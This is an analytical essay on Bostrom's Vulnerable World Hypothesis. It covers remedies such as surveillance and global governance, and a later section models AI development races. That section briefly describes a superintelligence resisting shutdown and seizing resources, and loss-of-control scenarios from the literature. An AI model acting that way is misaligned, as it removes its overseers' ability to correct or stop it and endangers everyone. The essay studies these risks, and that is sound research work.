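### Restricting technology

Bostrom quickly dismisses a complete halt to technological development. Because he counts ideas and institutions as technology, a halt would end nearly all inventive activity worldwide. He considers this unrealistic, and so harmful that achieving it would itself be an existential catastrophe. His broad definition makes the option easy to reject, but even a halt limited to machines and laboratory science would require the strong global governance it was supposed to replace, because somebody would have to stop every state from cheating.

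Giving up particular lines of research is more promising. Bostrom's example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make it easier to produce bomb material with less energy or in a smaller plant. The benefit would be slightly cheaper nuclear power, which doesn't seem to him worth the risk. He thinks the world would probably be better off if enriching uranium somehow became harder.

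The general principle is differential technological development, which Bostrom first put forward in 2002. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones, so that protection arrives first or at least soon afterwards. This can help even if people eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order still matters. Suppose a new weapon carries a 1 per cent risk of devastation in every month before a defence is ready. The total risk is about 21 per cent if the defence takes two years, and about 11 per cent if it takes one.

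The idea of differential technology development is much older than its name. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, who developed and spread defensive warfare techniques and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) use low-emission energy as a modern model. Governments have promoted it because it can replace a more harmful technology, and they propose using the relative timing of technologies in the same way to reduce other risks. People already understood the danger in both examples, but with a black ball, researchers may not know which technology to slow.

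Bostrom accepts that the principle makes no sense in his original urn metaphor, where the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. He therefore gives the balls textures that hint at their colour, and ties some of them together with strings, so that pulling out one drags others along. He also replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors seeking gold, glory and citations. This is more realistic, but it makes the principle harder to apply because nobody decides what everyone reaches for.

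Some of Bostrom's advice is still easy to follow. He says scientists shouldn't work on bioweapons, or on forms of geoengineering that would let one person drastically alter the climate. They should think carefully before speeding up DNA synthesis machines, and favour work on monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes. Some scientists will reply that if they don't develop something, somebody else will. Bostrom answers that scientists whose work doesn't change when a discovery is made are wasting time and money, and should stop for that reason.

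But the principle mostly delays the danger. In the invented example, if no defence ever arrives, the risk passes 90 per cent within twenty years and continues to rise. Bostrom therefore keeps differential technological development as a partial help, since it cannot protect against a technology whose destructive uses stay ahead of every defence.

### The "bleeding world"

Bostrom also raises a drawback of delay in a note to the 2019 paper. He thinks technological dangers are plausibly greater than natural ones, but only if the world isn't losing a great deal of value while it waits. He calls the possibility that it is losing value the "bleeding world hypothesis" and gives five ways it could be true.

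1. People alive now are dying, for example of ageing, and lose the much longer and better lives that advanced technology might have given them.
2. Suffering continues that better technology could prevent.
3. Natural disasters, or something stranger such as the end of a simulation that we live in, could destroy civilization before it reaches its potential.
4. Unknown physics might offer a way to create value at an explosive rate, for instance by producing new universes full of happy beings.
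5. Other superintelligent beings might want humanity to reach some stage of development soon, and care much less if it arrives late.

The last two are very speculative. The first assumes only that medicine can eventually do much more against ageing, and Bostrom later took it up. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people now alive would benefit most from the launch of superintelligent AI. He doesn't use the phrase "bleeding world" or cite the 2019 paper, but he has the same concern, that waiting is also unsafe because about 170,000 people die every day.

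He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If an immediate launch would kill everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching, and the answer changes a good deal if waiting makes the launch safer. Each year of delay exposes people to a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch but also gives researchers time to reduce the launch's risk. According to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, the best delay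 is a little over nine years.

These results count only the interests of people who already exist. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, and someone who gives them much weight could accept far longer delays. Bostrom left that analysis for later work and writes that it would matter to any overall judgement. So the 2026 paper makes the first part of the "bleeding world" note precise, but it does not establish that delay does more harm than good. Bostrom also warns that enforcing a pause could require a strong control apparatus of its own, so a pause may not be an easy way to avoid policing and governance.

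### Changing what people want

Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by perhaps only 5 or 10 per cent.

Nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a weapon that doesn't exist yet. Halving a group of several thousand would hardly help if one attacker is enough, but it would prevent the disaster if nearly all of them are needed. Bostrom suggests treating each tenfold range between these extremes as about equally likely, which is called a log-uniform distribution.

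He gives the reasoning in words, but it can also be calculated. Let *R* be the present size of the residual, and *K* the smallest size at which the technology would devastate civilization. Suppose *K* is spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over *D* powers of ten, with *R* at the top of the range. Halving the residual saves civilization only if *K* lies between *R*/2 and *R*. That interval has a logarithmic length of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, so halving the residual removes about 0.30/*D* of the risk. This is 10 per cent when *D* is 3 and 5 per cent when *D* is 6.

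*K* cannot be smaller than one person, so if the range runs down to one, *D* is the logarithm of *R*. Bostrom's 5 per cent then corresponds to a residual of about a million people, and his 10 per cent to about a thousand. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, it has about 8,000 members in a world of eight billion, and *D* is about 3.9. Halving the residual then removes just under 8 per cent of the risk. Removing half the risk would require shrinking the residual from 8,000 people to about 90.

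The answer would be very different if *K* were equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8,000. Most of its possible values would then be in the thousands, and halving the residual would halve the risk. Bostrom's assumption seems more reasonable for an unknown weapon, which might kill a million people per use or a billion, but it would be a poor guide to a weapon of known destructive power.

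Changing people's motives, or at least selecting people by their motives, could help more when few people have access to a technology. As long as a biological black ball still required expert skills and a particular type of laboratory, careful screening of job applicants could significantly reduce the risk and give governments time to prepare a more lasting solution.

Type-2a vulnerabilities also involve few actors, so a change of attitude in a handful of states could help a lot. Bostrom says "safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks such a change would be difficult, but easier than changing the minds of almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual. For Type-2b vulnerabilities, his example of doubled altruism shows that even a large moral improvement would avert disaster only if the private gain from the harmful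 action fell within a narrow range.

These estimates cover only the direct effects. Bostrom adds that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might become more cooperative and better able to support strong institutions. This indirect effect could matter more than the direct ones, but it would work partly through governance.

### Secrecy, access, deterrence and caution

Bostrom next considers four familiar measures that leave motives and the general pace of technology unchanged. Each has some use, but he finds none would work against every type of vulnerability.

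Secrecy cannot stop other people from making the same discovery. Existing classification systems mostly protect military and intelligence secrets, and few cover science. The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies block a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, but it does not apply to inventors who never seek a patent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 goes further and treats all information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment someone thinks of it. But the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb in 1979 despite a legal challenge from the government. US agencies also failed to stop the spread of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s.

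Voluntary restraint by scientists has done little better. Some researchers tried to hold back results on avian flu, and the public argument over whether to publish probably drew more attention to them. Bostrom concedes that this record is biased, because a successfully kept scientific secret might never become known. The known failures are good evidence that secrecy is unreliable, but they can't show how often it fails.

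Restricting access to materials and equipment works when the dangerous ingredient is rare, like enriched uranium, but not when it is already everywhere, like the glass and metal in "easy nukes". Biology lies between these cases. Access control in the field became more important after the anthrax letters of 2001, and American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must now assess the staff who work with them. But countries do not coordinate these rules globally, so an attacker can look for a country with weaker ones. The rules also focus on samples of microorganisms, while information and technology are a growing part of the danger.

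Deterrence would work on most extortionists, but not on everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

Caution is most relevant to Type-0 vulnerabilities. A careful laboratory might notice the hidden danger and stop, but this would achieve little if careless ones then went ahead with the same technology. In a Type-2a race, one side's caution may just let the other take the lead. In a Type-1 or Type-2b case, caution does almost nothing because many other people can act. More research on risk helps only if it leads to some further measure, and it may itself spread dangerous information.

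"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" assesses these measures mainly one at a time here, but they would achieve more together. Suppose that secrecy, access controls and deterrence each stop nine out of ten would-be attackers, and that they work independently. Then only one attacker in a thousand would get past all three, or eight out of 8,000. In "easy nukes", this would mean eight ruined cities, which is horrifying but far below the threshold for civilizational devastation. In "moderately easy bio-doom", where one release kills billions, it would mean the end of civilization. The case for stronger measures is therefore much better for the most destructive possible technologies than for Type-1 vulnerabilities as a whole.

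### The High-tech Panopticon

For those worst cases, Bostrom thinks a state would need to watch its citizens closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. Whether this is possible depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether officials can distinguish them from harmless behaviour. He believes that full use of existing technology could stabilize a considerable part of the range of Type-1 vulnerabilities.

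Bostrom illustrates an intense version of preventive policing with the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag's name is deliberately Orwellian. It continuously sends encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings in real time.

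If the software detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", an office complex staffed day and night. A "freedom officer" watches and listens, and may ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings may face arrest or another penalty. Wearers may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

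The system includes some protection for privacy. Software blurs intimate body parts and can conceal faces and names until an investigation needs them. AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymized clip, and at least ten of the citizens must vote to investigate before the authorities receive the full version. Bostrom offers these details as illustrations, not as a design.

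He writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives the world output figures needed to check this claim, both at market exchange rates and at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The table assumes populations of 7.7 billion in 2019 and 8.3 billion in 2026, and its output figures for 2026 are projections.

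| Year and measure | World output | Cost at $140 per person | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, market exchange rates | $88.5 trillion | $1.08 trillion | 1.2% |
| 2019, purchasing power parity | $140.6 trillion | $1.08 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2026, market exchange rates | $126.3 trillion | $1.16 trillion | 0.9% |
| 2026, purchasing power parity | $222.8 trillion | $1.16 trillion | 0.5% |

When the paper came out, the claim was therefore true at purchasing power parity but narrowly false at market rates. The World Bank's *The size of the world economy in 2019* gives a lower purchasing-power total, $133 trillion, but the share is still only 0.8 per cent. Market rates are probably the better test for cameras, chips and data storage, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing power parity suits local officers' wages. By 2026 the claim holds on both measures, though partly because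 of inflation. If the $140 had risen with American prices since 2019, the share at market rates would again be a little over 1 per cent.

The cost as a share of GDP would also vary widely around the average. A country with a GDP of $1,000 per person would have to spend 14 per cent of its GDP on the system. Richer states would probably have to pay much of this cost, since a biological attack could come from a single unwatched country.

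A more serious weakness is that $140 is only a supposition, for which Bostrom gives no breakdown. Staffing costs could vary enormously with the number of false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year and an officer spent five minutes on each alarm, the world would need about 240,000 officers working eight-hour shifts every day. At one false alarm per person per week, it would need over 12 million. Bostrom adds that at $140 the system would plausibly pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes and reducing spending on police, courts and prisons. That may be right, but he gives no figures for the savings.

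He sees two ways a society might come to accept such a system. It might drift into one as people adopt convenient devices, companies collect data for profit, and governments use surveillance against crimes that outrage the public. Or it might adopt one out of fear. After "easy nukes" had destroyed a few great cities, he expects strong support for locking up anyone who seemed to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting another attack, even if that meant imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Making only the suspects wear tags would be mild by comparison. If a vulnerability gave no such warning, the political will for strong prevention might never appear.

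### Which remedy for which vulnerability

Preventive policing matters most for Type-1 vulnerabilities. Governments could stabilize some of these with policing alone, if every state where an attack might begin were willing and able to carry it out.

Type-2a vulnerabilities mainly require global governance. Stronger control within states could make matters worse, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's ability to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda. Surveillance might help by making arms treaties easier to verify, but he thinks the overall effect is at least as likely to be harmful without a reliable way to settle international disputes.

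Bostrom calls the solution to "safe first strike" "trivial" if effective global governance exists. The governing institution would order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and carry out inspections as intrusive as necessary. It might also keep a nuclear arsenal in case somebody breaks the ban. This assumes the hard part is done, which is creating an institution that great powers will obey. Bostrom acknowledges this difficulty but says little about how to overcome it.

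The remedy for a Type-2b vulnerability depends on the harmful activity. In "worse global warming", states mainly need to agree on limits and make everyone share the burden. They don't have to watch individuals in real time, because dangerous emissions take years to build up, officials can penalize polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter if a few escape punishment. But in "runaway mob", a state might need exceptional surveillance powers.

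Some vulnerabilities require both preventive policing and global governance. Suppose a single malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions. Every state would then have to prevent its own citizens from releasing one, with almost perfect reliability, and somebody would have to deal with states that refused. Bostrom writes that a state which refused because it valued freedom or had a constitutional right to privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community". He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, except that it would impose a far larger risk on everyone else. For liberal democracies, this is the most uncomfortable implication of his argument. It follows only if the danger is this extreme and less intrusive protection would not be good enough, since he allows for "whatever other mechanisms" would be equally reliable.

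Neither remedy directly prevents a Type-0 accident, and Bostrom claims only that the two together could stabilize most vulnerabilities. He also recognizes that the remedies might create new dangers. For instance, leaders with great powers of surveillance could become more likely to make foolish decisions. If the remedies worked, though, research could safely continue even in a vulnerable world, avoiding much of the harm from delay that he describes in the "bleeding world" note.

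### Why not wait?

Someone could accept all this and still prefer to wait until a black ball is in sight. Bostrom doubts that the world would then act fast enough, and the Cold War is his main evidence.

For decades both superpowers accepted that they could be destroyed at any time, by accident or in a crisis that got out of control. Yet decades of effort led to only limited disarmament, and the threat remains.

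Nuclear disarmament is a strong example because the danger was enormous and nobody denied it, but Bostrom acknowledges complications in his notes. Nuclear weapons may have saved money overall by reducing spending on conventional forces, and a disarmament treaty might have had to cover those forces too to keep the peace stable. Some of the reluctance to disarm may therefore have been reasonable caution.

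Bostrom calls it "shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization" to assume, as an optimist might, that states failed to disarm because the risk was too small and that a worse threat would have forced them to cooperate. A more dangerous technology might create more political will, but it might also give states stronger reasons to cheat or to stay out of any agreement.

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence against Bostrom's pessimism, and he contrasts it with the slow response to global warming. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone, and states agreed on the protocol in 1987. This shows that countries can solve a global problem without a world government. But agreement took thirteen years, and it covered a small group of chemicals that industry could replace. These precedents show that cooperation varies with the problem, but we can't infer from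 so few cases how states would respond to a black ball.

Bostrom argues that governments may cooperate too slowly to prevent a disaster. They need time to understand why an arrangement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions. One unwilling country can delay the process for years, and by the time it agrees another may have changed its mind. There may be little time between a clear warning and disaster. Protection may even have to be in place before everyone can see the danger, for example if people could plausibly deny the threat or if explaining it publicly would show attackers what to do.

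The same problem affects policing, although states are improving their surveillance much faster than they are building global governance. Encryption makes the future of digital surveillance harder to predict, but wearable cameras could get around it by recording what people type and what appears on their screens. A reliable system would still take many years to build. In Bostrom's example, a leading laboratory publishes a paper in *Science*, and a week later a blogger seeking page views explains how anyone can use the result for mass destruction. Governments might then have hours or days to respond.

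Bostrom considers building systems for surveillance and preventive policing in advance and leaving most of them unused until an emergency. This would close the gap in preventive policing without immediately imposing full surveillance, but the systems could also become a tool of totalitarian rule. His case for acting early is strongest for a technology that spreads quickly and needs no rare materials. It is much weaker if the technology takes years to get from expert laboratories to the public, because governments could prepare in that time.

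### The strength of the conclusion

Bostrom concludes that the VWH provides a "pro tanto reason" to strengthen policing and global governance, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. He writes that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the VWH is true, but he does not estimate that probability.

The reason also supports only certain powers. For policing, it supports the ability to stop acts that an overwhelming majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. It does not directly support suppressing unpopular opinions or enforcing ordinary laws more harshly. For global governance, it supports the ability to prevent wars between great powers, halt arms races in weapons of mass destruction, and control other dangers on that scale. States could still disagree about nearly everything else.

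The argument doesn't require those powers to be legitimate, however. For the VWH's purposes, one dominant superpower that could impose its will in an emergency would be enough. Many people would consider that a strong reason to reject such an arrangement, and Bostrom's framework allows them to. He lists benefits beyond protection from black balls, including less crime and fewer wars, alongside the dangers of oppression and of a bad world government that nobody could replace. He offers "no judgment" on how these balance out. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument and still oppose both remedies if they believe the remedies would probably do more harm than the black balls they prevent.

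## How the paper presents AI risk as a coordination problem

Bostrom says very little about artificial intelligence in the 2019 paper. He leaves it out of the abstract and the conclusion. In the main text he lists it once among technologies that might tempt states to strike first, and otherwise treats it as a surveillance tool. Only four of the 55 notes mention it. Note 29, which is two sentences long, is the only place where he discusses the danger of building superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people in virtually every area.

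Bostrom's widely read earlier book, *Superintelligence* (2014), is mostly about whether people could control a superintelligent machine. Note 29 of the paper is about why a developer might launch one without being able to control it.

### What "Superintelligence" had already said

*Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage's review of the book, describes two of the book's central claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an agent as clever as Einstein could want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would still share certain intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. A superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal would therefore have reasons to resist being switched off and to take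 resources that people need.

Bostrom also argued that a single project might get far enough ahead to gain a "decisive strategic advantage" and dominate the world. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, reduces his core argument to numbered propositions that begin with this advantage and conclude that the risk is great because the machine's goals would probably differ from humanity's. In Oxford University Press's description of the book, humanity's fate also depends on the superintelligence's goals. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), written five days after the VWH paper appeared online, Kokotajlo reports that people still summed up the older picture as one AI, built by one project, improving itself without outside help. In this picture, a superintelligence with the wrong goal would be dangerous even if its makers had no competitors.

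Bostrom discussed competitors mostly near the end of *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 28*, Katja Grace's summary for an online reading group, covers his section on collaboration. He warned that if several projects are close to success and the first will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Collaboration would reduce that pressure, slow progress enough for people to respond more carefully, and spread the benefits more fairly. He wanted it to begin early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most. For now, he proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Brundage agreed that collaboration was critically important but found few concrete suggestions for getting companies in a competitive market to collaborate.

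The book also connected races with singletons, the unified world orders that Bostrom had defined in 2005. If the first superintelligence takes control of the world, a race without cooperation could end in complete coordination. AI might then end the semi-anarchic default condition by itself, for better or worse. Bostrom doesn't discuss this possibility in the 2019 paper.

The 2019 paper therefore mainly changed the emphasis. In the book, a race makes it harder to solve the control problem in time, whereas in note 29 the race itself makes AI a civilizational vulnerability and so, like nuclear weapons, a reason for stronger global governance.

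### A race in which safety costs speed

The mathematics behind note 29 predates the book. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

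A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

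In an example with two teams, enmity and *µ* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning with an AI that works. If one team gives up a percentage point of safety, its chance of winning rises to about 51 per cent. Its AI would still work 99 times in 100, so its chance of winning with an AI that works rises to about 50.5 per cent. The other team has the same reason to reduce its safety.

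Both teams stop cutting safety when it reaches a level of 0.5. Another cut would still improve a team's chance of winning, but winning is worth less when the AI has only a 50 per cent chance of working, so the gain no longer exceeds the added risk. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team has a 25 per cent chance of winning with an AI that works. Each would have had a 50 per cent chance if both had stayed at complete safety, so an enforceable agreement would make both better off.

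The same comparison gives the general formula. For each small unit of safety that a team gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*, so the expected gain is *e* × *s*/*µ*. The expected loss is 1/*n*, the team's existing chance of winning in a race with *n* teams, because it would now win with a more dangerous AI. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*). If *µ*/(*e* × *n*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

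The teams might also know more about their position. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *µ* set to 1.

| Teams and enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
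| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Reducing enmity always lowers the risk, and so does raising *µ*, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by giving up safety. When *µ* is close to zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. At a *µ* of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

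Teams are always safest when they don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Suppose the leader has a lead of *Δ* and a safety level of *s*. To overtake, the second team must accept a safety level of *s* − *Δ*, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. These payoffs are equal at *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where the second team has no reason to cut safety further. With an enmity of 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 takes an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

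This supports Bostrom's advice to begin collaborating before anyone knows who is ahead. It also complicates later agreements, because rivals may need to inspect one another's work to build trust, but inspection could reveal that the race is close. Armstrong and colleagues recognize that secrecy can undermine trust. They also suggest merging projects, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims, and favouring lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage.

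The model shows why well-informed teams might run a risk that all of them would rather avoid, but it can't be used to estimate how large the real risk is. *Superintelligence 28* includes comments by Brundage, who thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well and doubted that developers must always trade safety for capability. Customers may prefer a safer system, and an AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. If so, competition could encourage some precautions.

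The model also assumes that coming first is worth a great deal, which is more plausible if one project can suddenly leave the others behind. Brundage cites the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so one project is unlikely to improve much faster than the rest of the world. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Paul Christiano likewise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its capabilities changed very fast. Kokotajlo disagreed and used historical cases to argue that gradual progress could still give one side a decisive advantage. The pressure to cut safety depends partly on who is right, although developers may race even if coming first turns out to be worth less than they expected.

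The payoffs cover only the teams and leave out the risk they impose on everyone else, which makes the outcome look better than it is.

### The choice in note 29

Bostrom writes in note 29 that a race to build superintelligence could be a real-world Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors have incentives to risk devastation. The note accompanies "Castle Bravissimo", his example of the same kind of vulnerability, in which a bomb project might ignite the atmosphere. In unfavourable circumstances, a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI "before it is safe" and losing its lead to a developer willing to take greater risks.

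A developer could face this choice even if it cared only about the world's safety. Suppose that the leader's AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it launches now, and that another year of work would reduce this to 5 per cent. During that year, a less careful rival might launch first, with a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the leader puts the probability of the rival launching first at *q*, the total risk from waiting is 40*q* + 5(1 − *q*) per cent. Waiting is safer only when *q* is below about 43 per cent. If the leader thinks the rival has an even chance of launching first, the risk from waiting is 22.5 per cent, so launching now is safer.

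The rival may make the same calculation with the roles reversed. Each developer has to judge how careful the other is, and both may overestimate their own caution. The conclusion also assumes that the leader cannot persuade the rival to wait, which would no longer be true if they had an enforceable agreement.

In this example, the figures of 20, 5 and 40 per cent reflect how hard it is to make AI safe, while the rivalry determines whether anyone takes those risks. If making AI safe were easy, all three figures would be close to zero and the race would do little harm. Without rivals, the leader could do the extra year's work and avoid most of the danger. Note 29 describes a vulnerability that involves both problems.

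### Would a technical solution be enough?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, any team can be completely safe if it accepts a lower score. The technical problem is therefore already solved in the model, but the teams in the two-team example still run a 50 per cent risk of disaster because using the solution slows them down.

If we extend the model to include technical progress, a technical solution protects against a race only if developers can use it and still compete. If better methods halve the amount that safety takes off a team's score, the score becomes *c* − *s*/2. In the two-team example, if nobody knows any team's capability, both teams then choose complete safety and the risk disappears. The improvement is smaller when they know more. The risk falls from 67 to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 per cent if everyone knows both. By contrast, raising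 the highest achievable safety from 90 to 100 per cent without reducing its effect on the score changes nothing in the original example, because both teams stop at 50 per cent.

Even inexpensive safety measures would leave other dangers if they ensured only that an AI does what its developer wants. The physicist Michael Nielsen makes this objection in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) to proposals for "provably safe AI", which would come with very strong guarantees about its behaviour. He thinks these proposals would work only if good actors built the superintelligent systems. Bostrom names AI, along with biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and swarms of killer drones, as a possible future source of a "safe first strike" problem. In that case, reliable control might make matters worse, since a government is more likely to use a weapon it trusts.

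An AI can also do harm without having the wrong goals. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, expect economic and strategic pressures to push AI into higher-stakes work with broader permissions. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment, in which an AI's goals lead it to behave in ways its developers did not intend, or a malfunction unrelated to its goals. They argue that malfunctions might still happen after researchers had solved alignment, because they are difficult to rule out in advance. The argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate how likely any particular scenario is. It gives a good reason to keep safeguards around an AI even when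 its goals seem right.

### Would coordination be enough?

Coordination would remove the pressure described in note 29. If every developer agreed to wait and could verify that the others were waiting, the leader would no longer have to choose between an unsafe launch and defeat. But agreement alone cannot make a system safe. If the best available methods achieved only 90 per cent safety in the two-team example, an enforced agreement to use them would reduce the risk of disaster from 50 to 10 per cent. Removing the remaining risk would require better methods or a decision not to launch.

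A single worldwide project could still cause a Type-0 catastrophe by mistaking an unsafe AI for a safe one. Without competitors, it might have more time for testing but fewer independent critics. Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 28* lists the exchange of safety ideas among the benefits Bostrom expected from collaboration, but how much exchange a joint project would achieve depends on whether outsiders could examine its work.

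Strong global governance could avoid these technical problems by banning superintelligence, since states don't need to know how to make a machine safe in order to ban it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the similar option of building highly beneficial AI that lacks the power to transform the whole world. Forgoing superintelligence would mean losing any benefit that only it can provide. The ban would also have to last. If the necessary computing became cheap enough for small groups, an agreement among governments would no longer control everyone able to build the machine, and preventive policing would start to become necessary as well.

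Neither solution is therefore sufficient in every case. Either a cheap, reliable technical method that every developer used or a fully enforced ban would, on its own, remove the particular vulnerability in note 29. A less complete version of either would help, but the other would have to address the remaining risk.

### AI and the other types

Bostrom places the race to superintelligence under Type-2a, but different dangers from AI fit different parts of his typology. *ARCHES* describes how a very powerful AI could kill everyone as a side effect of changing the planet. People need a narrow range of physical conditions, while machines can already operate under the sea, in space and on Mars, so many large changes to the Earth would kill people without harming machines. In Bostrom's terms, this would be a Type-0 catastrophe if well-coordinated developers had overlooked the danger, and Type-2a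 if competing developers had known of it and launched because of a race.

AI could also contribute to a Type-1 vulnerability by making destruction easier for individuals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) covers bioterrorism under malicious use, separately from the danger that competitors may risk extinction to avoid their own defeat. Nielsen is especially concerned about "recipes for ruin", his term for simple, cheap and immensely destructive techniques. He expects superintelligent AI to discover phenomena that people don't yet suspect. If such recipes exist, AI could find them sooner, drawing balls from Bostrom's urn much faster than people can.

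Type-2b fits less naturally. Nielsen suggests taxing AI companies for harms such as misinformation and bias, much as governments might tax carbon emissions. These harms can build up from many profitable activities, but he doesn't argue that they would add up to civilizational devastation. He also describes building superintelligence as a collective action problem in which everyone who can take part has an incentive to do so. Even with many participants, this problem is closer to Type-2a, because one developer's system might be enough to cause the disaster.

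Elsewhere in the 2019 paper, AI is mostly a tool for controlling people, such as the monitoring software in the High-tech Panopticon. Similar software could also serve the regimes Bostrom imagines in note 48, which are willing to kill much of their own population to hold on to power or gain resources. Today such killing would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy, but a centralized AI police force could suppress the revolts, and robots could replace the workers.

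Bostrom calls this a special case of Type-2a but gives reasons to doubt it. A ruler with such a police force could stay in power without mass killing, and an automated economy might be rich enough to support everyone at little cost. These reasons suggest only that a ruler might not need to kill, so they would offer little protection from one who wanted to. AI could therefore help stabilize a Type-1 vulnerability while removing some of the ordinary limits on tyranny.

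### How later writers used the argument

Nielsen warns against approaching the VWH mainly through AI. He understands why people do, since superintelligence was a common worry and Bostrom was well known for writing about it. But he considers the hypothesis broader and wants readers to assess it on its own merits first. The 2019 paper supports this view. Its main examples come from nuclear weapons, biology, climate and particle physics, and its case for preventive policing would stand even if nobody ever built superintelligence.

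He then makes the most direct use of the hypothesis in the debate about AI. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which civilization is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He thinks many arguments about AI risk depend on which of the two hypotheses people believe, often without saying so. Someone who expects there to be no easy route to catastrophe will find warnings about superintelligence much less convincing. This explains some disagreements well, but people can also disagree about AI itself, such as how easily developers could control it.

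Nielsen also proposes a wider version of the alignment problem, which usually means making an AI's goals match what people want. He asks how to make the values and institutions of a liberal society, including its markets, favour protective technologies over dangerous ones. He doesn't claim to have a solution, but one would cover both AI and biology, and developers would no longer have to act against their own interests to be safe. He also observes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several ambitious people to found what became the leading AI companies, which would mean that publicizing the danger helped to start the race.

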